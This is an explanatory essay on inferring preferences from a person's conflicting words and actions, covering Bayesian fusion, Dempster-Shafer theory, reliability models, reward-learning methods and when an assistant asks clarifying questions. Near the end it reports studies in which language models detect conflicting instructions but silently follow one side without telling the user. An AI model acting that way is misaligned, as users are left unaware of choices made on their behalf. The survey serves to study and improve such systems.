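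The number of items is a poor guide to their influence, because a demonstration contains a series of actions and the model multiplies in a likelihood for each one. When Larian and colleagues gave a system five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most, because each one implies many comparisons with what the person could have done instead. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down more than demonstrations did.

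Baur and colleagues show that joint inference can tolerate a good deal of unexpected noise, as long as the noise isn't in the dominant cue. However, they generated all the feedback by computer from a single reward function, so the one-source assumption was true in every test. They leave real human feedback, with its biases and inconsistencies, to future work.

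## Separate sources behind conflicting words and actions

If a person's words and actions have separate sources, multiplying their likelihoods can produce a confident answer that neither supports. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from her words would confidently infer that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices would confidently infer that she prefers cake, so at least one of them must be wrong.

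### Toast, pasta or cake

Suppose the assistant can make Alice toast, pasta or cake, and initially considers all three equally probable. She says "toast" and then takes a slice of cake. According to the assistant's model of how people talk, someone who wants toast says "toast" 98% of the time, someone who wants pasta says it 2% of the time, and someone who wants cake says it once in 10,000 times. Its model of actions is the mirror image. Forced fusion gives these results:

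| Goal | Likelihood of saying "toast" | Likelihood of taking cake | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 16% |
| Pasta | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 67% |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.000098 | 16% |

Either cue alone would leave pasta at 2%. Combining the cues makes pasta the most probable option because it requires two events with a probability of 1 in 50 each, which together are more probable than a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Pasta is a poor match for both cues, whereas soup, in the earlier example of "something light" and beef, was at least a fair match for the words.

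The calculation is correct if the likelihoods are, but the figure of 0.0001 is very hard to justify. The assistant would need tens of thousands of observations to check that people who want toast take cake so rarely. If they took cake more than about once in 2,450 times, pasta would no longer be the most probable. If they took it once in 100 times, and people who want cake said "toast" equally often, pasta would fall to 2%, with toast and cake at 49% each. The conclusion therefore depends on the exact probability of very rare behaviour, which is what a model of people is least likely to get right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that when a misspecified model causes the conflict, every candidate has a very low likelihood under one cue or the other, and normalising the products will probably give "garbage".

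The assistant needs a hypothesis in which a cue is unrelated to the goal. Suppose each cue has a 0.1 probability of being unrelated, independently of the other. An unrelated cue is equally likely to indicate any of the three dishes, so its likelihood is one third whatever Alice wants. The likelihood of her saying "toast" is now 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.915 if she wants toast, 0.051 if she wants pasta and 0.033 if she wants cake. The likelihoods of her taking cake are the same with toast and cake swapped. Multiplying the two cues' likelihoods for each dish and normalizing gives 48% for toast, 48% for cake and 4% for pasta.

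This result doesn't depend much on the value of 0.1:

| Probability that each cue is unrelated to the goal | Toast | Pasta | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 67% | 16% |
| 0.001 | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 46% | 7% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

Even a probability of one in a thousand removes pasta's lead. Pasta becomes more probable again in the last row because the cues are so uninformative that the probabilities of all three dishes move back towards one third. In between, the assistant has no favourite but has narrowed the choice to the two dishes for which Alice gave strong evidence.

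### Zadeh's two doctors

Researchers have argued about a very similar case since 1979, when the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh used it to criticise Dempster's rule. The rule is part of Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to standard probability in which a source can assign belief to a set of possibilities, such as "meningitis or concussion", without dividing it between them. To combine two independent sources, we multiply their beliefs, discard contradictory combinations, and scale up the rest so that they sum to one.

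In Zadeh's example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of meningitis and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. Another gives concussion 99% and a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis they both consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 belongs to pairs of diagnoses that contradict each other. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) explains that dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

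Standard probability has the same problem. When sources assign belief only to single possibilities, as the doctors do, Dempster's rule multiplies their beliefs just as Bayes' rule does with a flat prior. The doctors' result is more extreme than Alice's only because each doctor gives one disease a probability of exactly zero.

*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) questions the scaling step and proposes a test of whether two sources can be combined at all. The test uses a table with a row for each individual and a column for each source. The sources are combinable only if we can fill in each column in the proportions its source gives without any row contradicting itself. The doctors fail this test because nothing the second doctor considers possible is compatible with meningitis. But the test seems too strict for noisy cues, because it also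 rejects sources that disagree only mildly, such as one that gives two alternatives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and another that gives them 1/3 and 2/3.

Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the fault was in Zadeh's model of the doctors, not in Dempster's rule. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, develops this reply by treating each diagnosis as a separate variable and assuming only that at least one doctor has named the right disease. Dempster's rule then assigns 98% of the belief to "meningitis or concussion". Converting the result to ordinary probabilities gives 49.5% for meningitis, 49.5% for concussion and 1% for a tumour.

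*DSmT*, which presents a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original one open. That is true, but the modification seems justified. The original assumes that both doctors are reliable. If they were, a tumour would be the only remaining possibility and Dempster's rule would be right. We find that answer absurd because we don't believe the assumption.

*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) describes two other remedies. One treats conflicting evidence as no evidence, which would leave 99.99% of the belief unassigned and lose the doctors' only point of agreement, that a tumour is unlikely. The other discounts each source according to its reliability before combining them. If each doctor has a 10% chance of being unreliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and a tumour 1%, and leaves 5% unassigned. This result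 is almost the same as the assistant's revised belief about Alice.

### Four hypotheses about the two cues

Discounting is a special case of a more general model. A cue tracks the goal if it depends on the goal in the way the assistant's likelihood describes. There are then four hypotheses: both cues track the goal, only the words do, only the actions do, or neither does. With *w* for the words, *a* for the actions and *g* for the goal,

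p(w, a | g) = q_both × p(w | g) × p(a | g)
+ q_words × p(w | g) × u(a)
+ q_actions × u(w) × p(a | g)
+ q_neither × u(w) × u(a).

Each *q* is the prior probability of one hypothesis, and *u* is the probability of a cue that is unrelated to the goal. With a 10% failure rate for each cue, Alice's case looks like this:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | What Alice wants, if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
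| Both cues track the goal | 81% | 1% | Pasta, 67% |
| Only the words do | 9% | 47% | Toast, 98% |
| Only the actions do | 9% | 47% | Cake, 98% |
| Neither does | 1% | 5% | Each dish, 33% |

The hypothesis that both cues track the goal has by far the highest prior probability, but if it were true, what Alice said and did would be extremely unlikely. Forced fusion gives pasta because it uses only the first row.

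*Reliability and Dependence in the Combination of Evidence* (Pichon, 2024) uses a model of this kind to show what different combination rules assume. Dempster's rule is right if both sources are reliable, and discounting each source before combining them is right if they fail independently. If exactly one source is reliable, the right answer is a weighted average of the two beliefs, not of the options themselves. For Alice, equal weights give toast and cake 49% each and pasta 2%. For someone who says 18 degrees and sets 23, the combined belief has a peak at each of those temperatures and none at 21.5.

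When failures are independent, the sum of four terms simplifies. If the words fail with probability ε_w and the actions with probability ε_a, it becomes

p(w, a | g) = [(1 − ε_w) p(w | g) + ε_w u(w)] × [(1 − ε_a) p(a | g) + ε_a u(a)].

The assistant can therefore keep multiplying likelihoods, as long as it gives each one a floor. For Alice, the floor is 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033, and no goal's likelihood can fall below this under either cue. Without the floor, her words favoured toast over cake by 9,800 to 1, which alone almost ruled out cake. With it, they favour toast by 27 to 1, and stronger words could never raise this above 28 to 1.

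A floor is an extreme kind of heavy tail. A Student-t likelihood keeps falling slowly with distance, but a likelihood with a floor levels off, so a cue that is far enough away has no influence on the estimate. Gagnon, Desgagné and Bédard (2016), in *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression*, credit Box and Tiao (1968) with the first Bayesian solution to the problem of outliers. The 1968 solution mixed a normal curve with a wider one, like the earlier model of careful and careless statements. Making the wider curve flat gives a floor.

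The simplification doesn't hold if the cues tend to fail together. For example, a guest in the house might affect both what Alice says and what she takes. Suppose each cue still fails 10% of the time, but half of each cue's failures coincide with a failure of the other. The priors are then 85% for both cues tracking the goal and 5% for each of the other hypotheses. After "toast" and the cake, the probability that neither cue tracks the goal is 33%, and the probability of pasta rises from 4% to 13%, so the assistant should be less confident that the answer is either toast or cake.

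### Where the analogy with perception fails

In the four-hypothesis model, as in causal inference about lights and sounds, a large conflict is evidence against a common source. But the perceptual model doesn't cover what the assistant should do next. In the first experiment by Körding and colleagues, participants reported the positions of a light and a sound separately. If the two came from different places, there were two correct answers, and participants knew which was for the light and which was for the sound. By contrast, nobody has told the assistant whether to serve the goal behind Alice's words or the one behind her actions.

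Two objects can also be in different places, so a participant who separates them can be right about both locations. But a room has only one temperature at a time. If a person wants 18 degrees for one reason and 23 for another, an assistant that estimates both preferences correctly must still choose a temperature.

"Separate sources" also means something different for words and actions than it does in perception. In perception, the sources are two objects, each with a position. When one person's words and actions conflict, the person may have two goals, or one goal and a cue that provides no information about it. Someone might say "toast" to impress friends, as a joke or on behalf of a guest, and might take cake out of habit, by mistake or in a moment of weakness.

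The four-hypothesis model doesn't distinguish between words that are meaningless and words that express a different goal. Under the hypothesis that only Alice's actions track the goal being estimated, her words have the same flat likelihood in both cases. The 47% for that hypothesis therefore includes cases where the assistant can safely ignore what she said and cases where ignoring it would neglect something she cares about. A participant who ignores the light when judging the sound doesn't have this problem, because nobody's interests depend on the light.

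The model's designer also chose to give Alice a single goal. We could instead give her one goal about health and another about pleasure, and let her words depend on the first and her actions on the second. Her words and actions might be just as likely under this model, so the conflict between them couldn't by itself show which model was right.

### Finding out which cue to trust

The assistant can't tell from the size of a conflict which cue has failed, so it has to get the cues' failure rates from somewhere other than the conflict. In Alice's case, the two hypotheses in which only one cue tracks the goal are equally probable because the assistant assumed equal failure rates. If it assumed a rate of 20% for words and 5% for actions, the same evidence would give probabilities of 79% for cake, 18% for toast and 4% for pasta.

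Philosophers have studied a similar problem with witnesses. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann describe each source by two numbers. *p* is the probability that the source reports a claim when the claim is true, and *q* is the probability that it reports the claim when the claim is false. For a truth-teller, *q* is 0. For a randomiser, whose reports don't depend on the truth, *p* and *q* are equal. For a partially reliable source, *q* is between 0 and *p*.

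Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, give a formula for combining such reports. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of *h*, and *n* independent and equally reliable sources report that it is true while *m* report that it is false, its posterior probability is

h / (h + (1 − h) × (q/p)ⁿ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))ᵐ).

Suppose the only options are toast and cake, with *h* at 0.5, *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2. Alice's words count as a report for toast and her actions as a report against it. Their factors, 4 and 1/4, cancel, so the probability of toast stays at 50%. If a third independent source supports toast, the probability rises to 80%.

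The third source has to be independent. If Alice's partner says she wants toast, but only because she told him, his report adds nothing to hers. Bovens and Hartmann illustrate this with a murder investigation. One witness reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. Their reports fit together well, but this means little if the witnesses conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest.

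Haenni and Hartmann also describe a source that is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. If a source is reliable with probability 0.9, and says "toast" a third of the time when it answers at random, then *q* is 0.1 × 1/3, the same floor of 0.033 as before. They stress that such a model represents what we know about a source, which may differ from how the source behaves. The 0.9 therefore describes the assistant's knowledge of Alice, and should change as the assistant learns more about her.

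With more sources, comparing them can sometimes reveal which ones have failed. Many published values of the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, differed by several times their stated uncertainty. In *Understanding Data Better with Bayesian and Global Statistical Methods*, Press treated each of 13 measurements as either right, meaning compatible with its own error bars, or wrong. This is the same idea as the four-hypothesis model, but with 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations. He calculated the probability that each measurement was right and estimated from the data how often such measurements are right, instead of fixing that rate in advance.

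The probability that all 13 were wrong was 0.3%. According to *Median Statistics, H_0, and the Accelerating Universe*, the method gave a value of 74 kilometres per second per megaparsec, with a 95% range of 66 to 82. An assistant with only one statement and one action can't use this method, because two conflicting cues have no majority.

#### Using a track record

The assistant might also learn from earlier conflicts. Suppose it has found out, for ten earlier meals, whether Alice was happier with what she had said or with what she had taken. Her actions were the better guide eight times and her words twice. If the assistant started with no view about which was better, it should expect her actions to be the better guide 75% of the time. If exactly one cue tracks the goal, the probabilities are then 74% for cake, 25% for toast and 2% for pasta.

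But the assistant needs a measure of how happy she was that doesn't come from her words or actions. If it counts eating the cake as proof that she wanted cake, it will always judge her actions more reliable than her words.

The same problem can arise less obviously when the assistant judges reliability by whether a report agrees with what it already believes. Suppose it is 90% sure that Alice prefers cake to toast, and thinks there is a 90% chance that her words are reliable and a 10% chance that they are no better than a coin flip. When she says "toast", the chance that her words are reliable falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.05), or 64%. This is reasonable if the earlier belief came from independent evidence. But if it came entirely from watching her eat, the assistant has used her actions to discredit her words without checking whether her actions were reliable.

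#### Looking for a steady gap

Repeated observations can show whether a gap is due to noise. In the thermostat example, if a statement and a setting both reflect one preference, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.8 degrees. If the errors are independent from evening to evening, the average difference over ten evenings has a standard deviation of 0.57 degrees. An average gap of five degrees would then be 8.8 standard deviations from zero, too large to plausibly be noise.

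We would expect a steady gap if the person had two goals, but it has other explanations. Pichon distinguishes irrelevant sources, such as a broken watch, from sources that misreport the information they have, such as a sensor with a systematic bias. A biased sensor is still useful once we know the bias. Bovens and Hartmann similarly point out that a consistent liar's reports would be perfectly informative to anyone who knew they were always false. A broken watch is just as steady, but it can't be corrected this way.

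The explanations make different predictions about what else should happen:

| Explanation | Over many evenings | If the person aims for an assigned temperature | If circumstances change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The gap averages out | Both cues scatter around the target | Both cues move together |
| Steady bias in one cue | The gap persists | The gap persists | Both cues move together, and the gap persists |
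| One uninformative cue | The gap may persist | The cue may or may not follow the target | One cue doesn't respond to changes in preference |
| Two goals | The gap persists | The gap disappears | Either cue can move without the other |

Comparing the results of the rationality coefficient's calibration exercise with everyday behaviour might reveal two goals, though the exercise alone can't. Someone might usually say 18 degrees but set the thermostat to 23. If they both say and set about 21 when asked to aim for 21, then neither careless speech nor a radiator beside the thermostat explains the usual gap. If the five-degree gap remains during the exercise, a bias is more likely.

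Changes in context help in a similar way. If energy prices rise and the person starts saying 16 but still sets 23, that suggests the statement reflects what they think a household ought to do. If they have a fever and set 25 but still say 18, the statement doesn't seem to track comfort. Neither observation is conclusive, since people may become more careless when ill, but together they would be hard to explain as noise in a single preference.

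These checks matter because when a cue fits badly, the fault may lie in the model instead of the cue. *Bayesian 'Hyper-Parameters' Approach to Joint Estimation* describes a method that weights each set of astronomical measurements by how well the set fits the model. It warns that a low weight doesn't necessarily mean an experiment is bad, and recommends looking for systematic effects or a better model. Likewise, an assistant that gives little weight to what someone says should consider whether it has misunderstood what their words are about.

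### When a compromise is right

Averaging is the right way to estimate a preference if both cues are noisy reports of it and the preference lies on a scale. Many everyday disagreements between words and actions are probably like this. To check how the four-hypothesis model treats them, we can apply it to the thermostat. Suppose the person could prefer any temperature from 10 to 30 degrees, an unrelated cue is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and each cue has a 10% chance of being unrelated.

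| Statement and actions | Both track the preference | Only the statement | Only the actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 23 | 94% | 3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 18 and 23 | 29% | 34% | 34% | 4% |
| 14 and 23 | Under 0.1% | 47% | 47% | 5% |

For 22 and 23, the assistant can use the weighted average of 22.7 with little risk. For 18 and 23, the average is still plausible, partly because the model's prior probability that both cues track the preference is 81%. For 14 and 23, the average is almost irrelevant. The two middle columns are equal in every row, even though the actions are more precise than the statement, because precision affects how well we can estimate the preference from a cue that tracks it, but not how likely the cue is to track it.

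A compromise can also make sense when the cues disagree strongly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who has said she wants the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. The researchers represent her words by a reward function that gives each hour nine times the weight of each dollar, and her past choices by one that does the reverse.

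Her true preference may well be in between. If the two weights always add up to 10 and the weight on cost rises from 1 to 9, the best flight changes from the $9 one to the $6 one at a weight of 2.5, to the $2 one at about 4.3, and to the $1 one at 8. The two intermediate flights are best over more than two thirds of this range. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want a combined belief to include intermediate trade-offs. They use this requirement to judge methods such as their own Multitask Inverse Reward Design. They also want the combined belief to allow for one source being wrong about how much a particular feature matters.

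We know how each flight scores on cost and time, but not how the three dishes score on health and taste. Pasta might be a good compromise too, if Alice cares about both. Suppose toast scores 9 for health and 1 for taste, and cake scores the reverse. If pasta scores 6 for both, it has the highest total when the two matter equally. If it scores 3 for both, it is never the best choice, whatever weights she gives them. The likelihoods of 0.02 don't contain this information, so the 67% for pasta doesn't show that it is a good compromise.

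Multiplying can also be right when the cues express limits instead of estimates. If two friends are sharing one dish, and one will eat only toast or pasta and the other only cake or pasta, they should have pasta, even if it is neither's favourite. Alice's case would be similar if her words and actions showed what she would accept, but a person who says "toast" usually isn't ruling out everything else.

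Even if a person has two separate goals, they may want something in between. Someone who thinks 18 degrees is proper but finds 23 comfortable might be happiest at 20.5, if they care about both equally and mind large departures from either much more than small ones. If *a* is the importance of propriety and *b* the importance of comfort, and the cost of missing each goal grows with the square of the distance, the best temperature is

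(a × 18 + b × 23) / (a + b).

This compromise has the same form as the reliability-weighted average, but the weights mean something different. Suppose the person gets a better thermostat, which halves the standard deviation of their settings from 1 degree to 0.5. A reliability-weighted average would rise from 21.5 to 22.5 degrees. But the new thermostat hasn't made comfort more important to them, so the best compromise between their goals is still 20.5 degrees.

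## What an assistant can do while the conflict is unresolved

After Alice says "toast" and takes cake, the four-hypothesis model gives each dish a probability of 48%. The assistant may learn more later, but it has to choose an action now, even if that action is to wait. Krasheninnikov and colleagues divide its task into three parts: getting something useful done, learning what Alice wants, and staying able to provide it after finding out. An assistant can't settle every question before it starts, and as they point out, a household robot shouldn't have to learn how to paint the walls before it bakes a cake.

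### What the combined belief should contain

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, takes two reward functions as input, one learned from each source. Each gives a weight to every feature of an outcome, such as the number of cakes or slices of toast, and adds up the results. The method returns a range of reward functions that the person might have. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want this range to have four properties:

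- It allows for separate errors in each feature. One source may be right about cake and the other about toast, so the range includes every reward function that takes each weight from either source.
- It includes trade-offs between those of the two sources.
- It keeps what the sources agree on. If both lead a robot to use soap when it washes dishes, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap.
- It is balanced. The behaviour that each source favours appears about equally often, so neither source wins just because its numbers are larger.

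None of the seven methods they compare meets the strictest version of all four.

### Sampling from two reward functions

To draw one reward function, Multitask Inverse Reward Design follows three steps:

1. Pick a random number *b* between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviour. Each example has a probability of *b* of coming from an agent that pursues the first reward function, and otherwise comes from one that pursues the second.
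3. Find the single reward function that best explains the whole set, as if one noisily rational person had produced it.

Repeating these steps gives the range. If *b* is 0.7, about 70% of the simulated agents make toast and the rest make cake, and the fitted reward function leads to the same mixture.

This guarantees that following a reward function from the range does no worse than following the worse of the two inputs. Suppose that, by Alice's true reward function, toast is worth 10 and cake 2. An agent that makes toast 70% of the time and cake the rest will average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and any other mixture will also average between 2 and 10. The guarantee requires rewards that are linear in the features, an agent that plans with the same noisy rationality as the model, and the same environment. It also doesn't help if both inputs are bad.

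Averaging the reward functions has no such guarantee. Suppose one source values health and the other taste, and neither reward function includes nuts. Toast scores best on health and cake scores best on taste, and both are nut-free. A granola bar full of nuts is fairly healthy and fairly tasty, so it scores best on the average. If Alice is allergic to nuts, following the average is worse for her than following either source.

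### Making dough, then stopping

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into dough and then into cake or toast, or it can turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps is reversible. Before each action, the robot subtracts a penalty for how much the action would reduce its ability to pursue the reward functions in the range. The penalty applies only to the next action, so the robot can begin a plan and pause before a step that closes off an option.

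In one test, the first source rewarded only cake and the second only toast. The robot's best response was to make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop. The reward for toast stayed at 1, while the reward for cake ranged from 0.01 to 0.7. Adding the two reward functions always led the robot to make toast. Multitask Inverse Reward Design led it to make toast much less often, because the method balances the behaviour each reward function produces rather than the sizes of the rewards. Even a small reward can lead an agent rewarded only for cake to bake one. But the robot sometimes did nothing, because the fitted reward functions could give dough a negative value.

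One method they compared was the Gaussian average. When both sources are equally noisy, it estimates each weight as the midpoint between the two inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.71. This is reliability-weighted averaging applied to reward weights instead of temperatures, and again the standard deviation doesn't depend on how far apart the inputs are.

The fixed spread caused problems even when the sources agreed. When one gave cake a weight of 1 and the other about 0.1, the average was 0.55. With the fixed spread, that average implied a 22% probability that the person dislikes cake, so the robot refused to bake one even though both weights were positive.

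In another test, the right action depends on why the sources disagree, so no method can be right in every case. One source gave cake a weight of 3, the other gave toast a weight of 3, and both gave pasta a weight of 1. If one source is entirely right, the person wants cake or toast, and the robot should make dough. But if each source has exaggerated its favourite, the person may want pasta, and the robot should save the flour. Multitask Inverse Reward Design made dough, while a variant that also simulates agents with every combination of the two sources' weights saved the flour.

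A broader belief is more likely to include the truth but may prevent the robot from acting. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend the original method when the robot has to act and the variant when including the truth matters more. For Alice's assistant, the choice probably depends on how much flour is left.

### When intermediate preferences deserve weight

In the earlier flight example, the assistant should give weight to intermediate preferences because Alice's request for the shortest flight and her history of choosing cheap ones could each exaggerate how she trades money for time. The assistant can also narrow the range by asking whether she would pay $4 more to save three hours. Her answer rules out either the two cheaper flights or the two faster ones.

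Multitask Inverse Reward Design doesn't handle this case well. Its simulated agents nearly always choose the $9 flight of one hour or the $1 flight of nine hours. In both, the dollars and hours add up to 10, compared with 8 and 7 for the two intermediate flights. A single linear reward function can therefore reproduce an even mixture of the extremes only by placing a positive value on both price and duration, as if Alice enjoyed paying more and travelling longer. This does limited harm among these four flights, but an assistant that used the same reward function elsewhere would book a ten-hour flight for $10. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a range for use in a new environment has to contain the true reward function, not just one that leads to the same behaviour in the old environment.

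The experiments were also very simple, with one toy environment whose rules the robot knew and mostly hand-written reward functions. The researchers didn't test how well any method guides questions. In a realistic environment, each draw from the range could take a lot of computation, because it requires a full round of reward inference.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity about a reward function if each leaves different things ambiguous. But it adds that most sources from a single environment seem to be ambiguous in similar ways. The theorem doesn't address sources that contradict each other. When estimates of someone's preferences are uncertain or in conflict, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends keeping options open for that person as well, by preserving their ability to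 shape their own future, including their freedom to change their mind.

### When to ask

The cooking robot that Ghose and colleagues built, which uses a method called BALI, can act on its current belief or ask a question. When it acts, it uses the weighted score mentioned earlier, which for an action *a* is

S(a) = Σ w_g F_g(a) + Σ w_l F_l(a).

Here F_g(a) is how well action *a* fits an inferred goal *g*, F_l(a) is how well it fits a stated preference *l*, and w_g and w_l are the weights.

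We can apply this to the person who asked for "something light" and took out beef. Suppose that grilling the beef scores 0.9 for the inferred goal and 0.1 for the stated preference, washing lettuce scores the reverse, and heating stock for soup scores 0.6 for both. With equal weights, soup wins with 1.2 against 1.0 for each of the others. If the designer doubles the weight on stated preferences, lettuce wins with 1.9 against 1.8 for soup. The score doesn't measure whether the words and actions conflict. It also counts the words twice, because the robot uses them to infer the goals and adds them again as preferences.

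The rule for asking depends on entropy, a measure of how widely the robot's belief is spread over the possible goals. Entropy is 0 when the robot is certain, and log *n* when *n* goals are equally probable. The robot asks when

H(g) > C(t) × log n,

where H(g) is the entropy and C(t) is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't ask too often. Alice's probabilities of 48%, 48% and 4% give an entropy of 76% of the maximum. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.5 over ten minutes, the robot can ask her again after about five.

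The robot then chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in entropy. For example, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled separates oatmeal from a fruit parfait.

Asking questions helped the robot a lot in the 967 simulated cooking sessions, and it needed only about two per session. With the smaller of two language models, it named the right dish 75% of the time when it could ask, compared with 57.5% when it couldn't. On average, its last wrong guess came within the first 7% of a session, instead of about 60% of the way through. Mistaken steps fell from 4.9 to 4.1 per recipe, or to 3.1 with the larger model.

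Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot arm and members of their research group. In one, the robot asked whether a participant would use the pan or the bowl, and correctly concluded from the answer, "the bowl", that they were making a salad. But since the simulated cooks never contradicted themselves, the results don't show whether a conflict between words and actions would make the robot ask.

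### Why the average never prompts a question

Whether such a rule responds to conflict depends on the belief it is based on. For the thermostat, the table compares the weighted average with the four-hypothesis model, under the same assumptions as before.

| Statement and actions | Standard deviation, weighted average | Standard deviation, four hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 23 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
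| 18 and 23 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| 14 and 23 | 0.83 | 4.8 |

Suppose the assistant asks a question whenever the standard deviation of its estimate exceeds 1.5 degrees. With the four-hypothesis model, it will ask when the cues are 18 and 23 but not when they are 22 and 23. With the weighted average, the standard deviation is 0.83 degrees however far apart the cues are, so the assistant will never ask, even if the person says 10 and sets 30. Lowering the threshold below 0.83 would make it ask every time, even when the cues agree.

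Forced fusion can be even worse when the options are separate. In Zadeh's example of the two doctors, fusing their opinions makes it certain that the patient has a tumour, so the entropy is zero and the rule gives no reason to ask for another test.

### What an answer is worth

A measure of uncertainty also doesn't account for what is at stake. An assistant could be very unsure which of two mugs someone prefers, but asking may not be worth the interruption. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking only if the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which the assistant asks the question with the highest net value and acts once no question has a positive net value.

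Suppose the harm from a wrong thermostat setting grows with the square of the error. A perfect answer then removes an expected harm equal to the variance. With the four-hypothesis model, this is 0.9 when the two values are 22 and 23, 7 when they are 18 and 23, and 23 when they are 14 and 23. With the weighted average, it is 0.7 in every case, so a better rule for deciding when to ask can't make up for a belief that doesn't reflect the conflict.

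Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system uses a language model to propose what the user might mean, simulates possible answers to a question, and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. They tested it on simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden ones, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked.

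The system also takes into account that users may correct a mistake without being asked. In a test with ambiguous questions, it was the only method that needed less clarification overall when users could correct its answers. This suggests that the assistant could sometimes choose a temperature and let the person adjust it. However, language models played the users in these tests, and a real person's correction may be biased. Turning up the dial is another action, so the habit or faulty placement that affected earlier actions may affect it too.

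A spoken answer also has a weakness, because it is another statement and can be wrong for the same reason as the first. If Alice's answer has an independent 10% chance of being unrelated to what she wants, asking her raises the assistant's chance of serving the right dish from 48% to about 91%. But if she said "toast" to impress her friends, and they are still at the table, she will probably say it again, and her answer will add no information. The assistant could ask a better question by mentioning the conflict, or it could ask after her friends have left.

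Asking people which source to trust may not help either. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, as few as two of a person's choices predicted their preferences as well as a prompt they had written. But when participants picked whether an AI agent should rely on their choices or their prompt, they often picked the less accurate one. An assistant might therefore learn more by offering Alice both dishes than by asking her to describe what she likes.

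### Conditional advice and reversible trials

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists six things an assistant can do: commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask for clarification, verify a fact, defer, or try something reversible. For the thermostat, conditional advice might be "18 if you want to save energy, 23 if you want to be comfortable", and a reversible trial might be 21 degrees for an hour.

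One study tested five language models on 541 invented cases in which an assistant has stored conflicting memories of a user and nothing in those memories settles which applies. Some of the conflicts are between what users report about themselves and what their behaviour implies, so the test is unusually close to Alice's case. Two other language models graded the answers out of 20. The average was about 12 when sources contradicted each other, 15 when a preference depended on an unstated context, and 10 to 11 when behaviour kept changing. All five models were better at describing a conflict than at asking the question that would resolve it.

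Fixed rules, such as always trusting the same source or the most recent memory, did poorly. Yang and colleagues therefore had the models choose one of the six actions before writing a reply. This improved the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o but made little overall difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The grading scheme rewards caution and questions, so it is partly based on the assumption that users need them.

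The assistant also has to remember the conflict. When Yang and colleagues had four memory systems extract the same information from conversations, the systems kept everything needed to see the conflict in 46% to 92% of cases. In many cases, they kept the facts but lost who had said them or when they applied.

### Noticing a contradiction and acting on it

Language models often detect a conflict without telling the user. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse adviser. When asked whether the roles were compatible, the models mentioned a conflict or tension in 96% of their answers. When given an ordinary task instead, they didn't mention the conflict in half of their answers, and in 45% they followed one role and dropped the other. Even among the answers that seemed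 to compromise, 35% leaned to one side. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports a similar gap for contradictory requirements within one instruction, which commercial models detected well but often didn't point out. *Beyond Preference Following* (2026) studies conflicts between a user's stored writing preferences and their current request, where the model has to decide whether to follow the preferences, balance them against the request or set them aside.

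Robots have a similar problem with instructions that make no sense. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. They gave each model simulated tasks it could usually do, then changed the instructions to contradict themselves, name missing objects, assume something is where it isn't, or demand something physically impossible. The models still completed the original task in 22% to 77% of these cases, compared with 79% to 99% when the instructions were valid.

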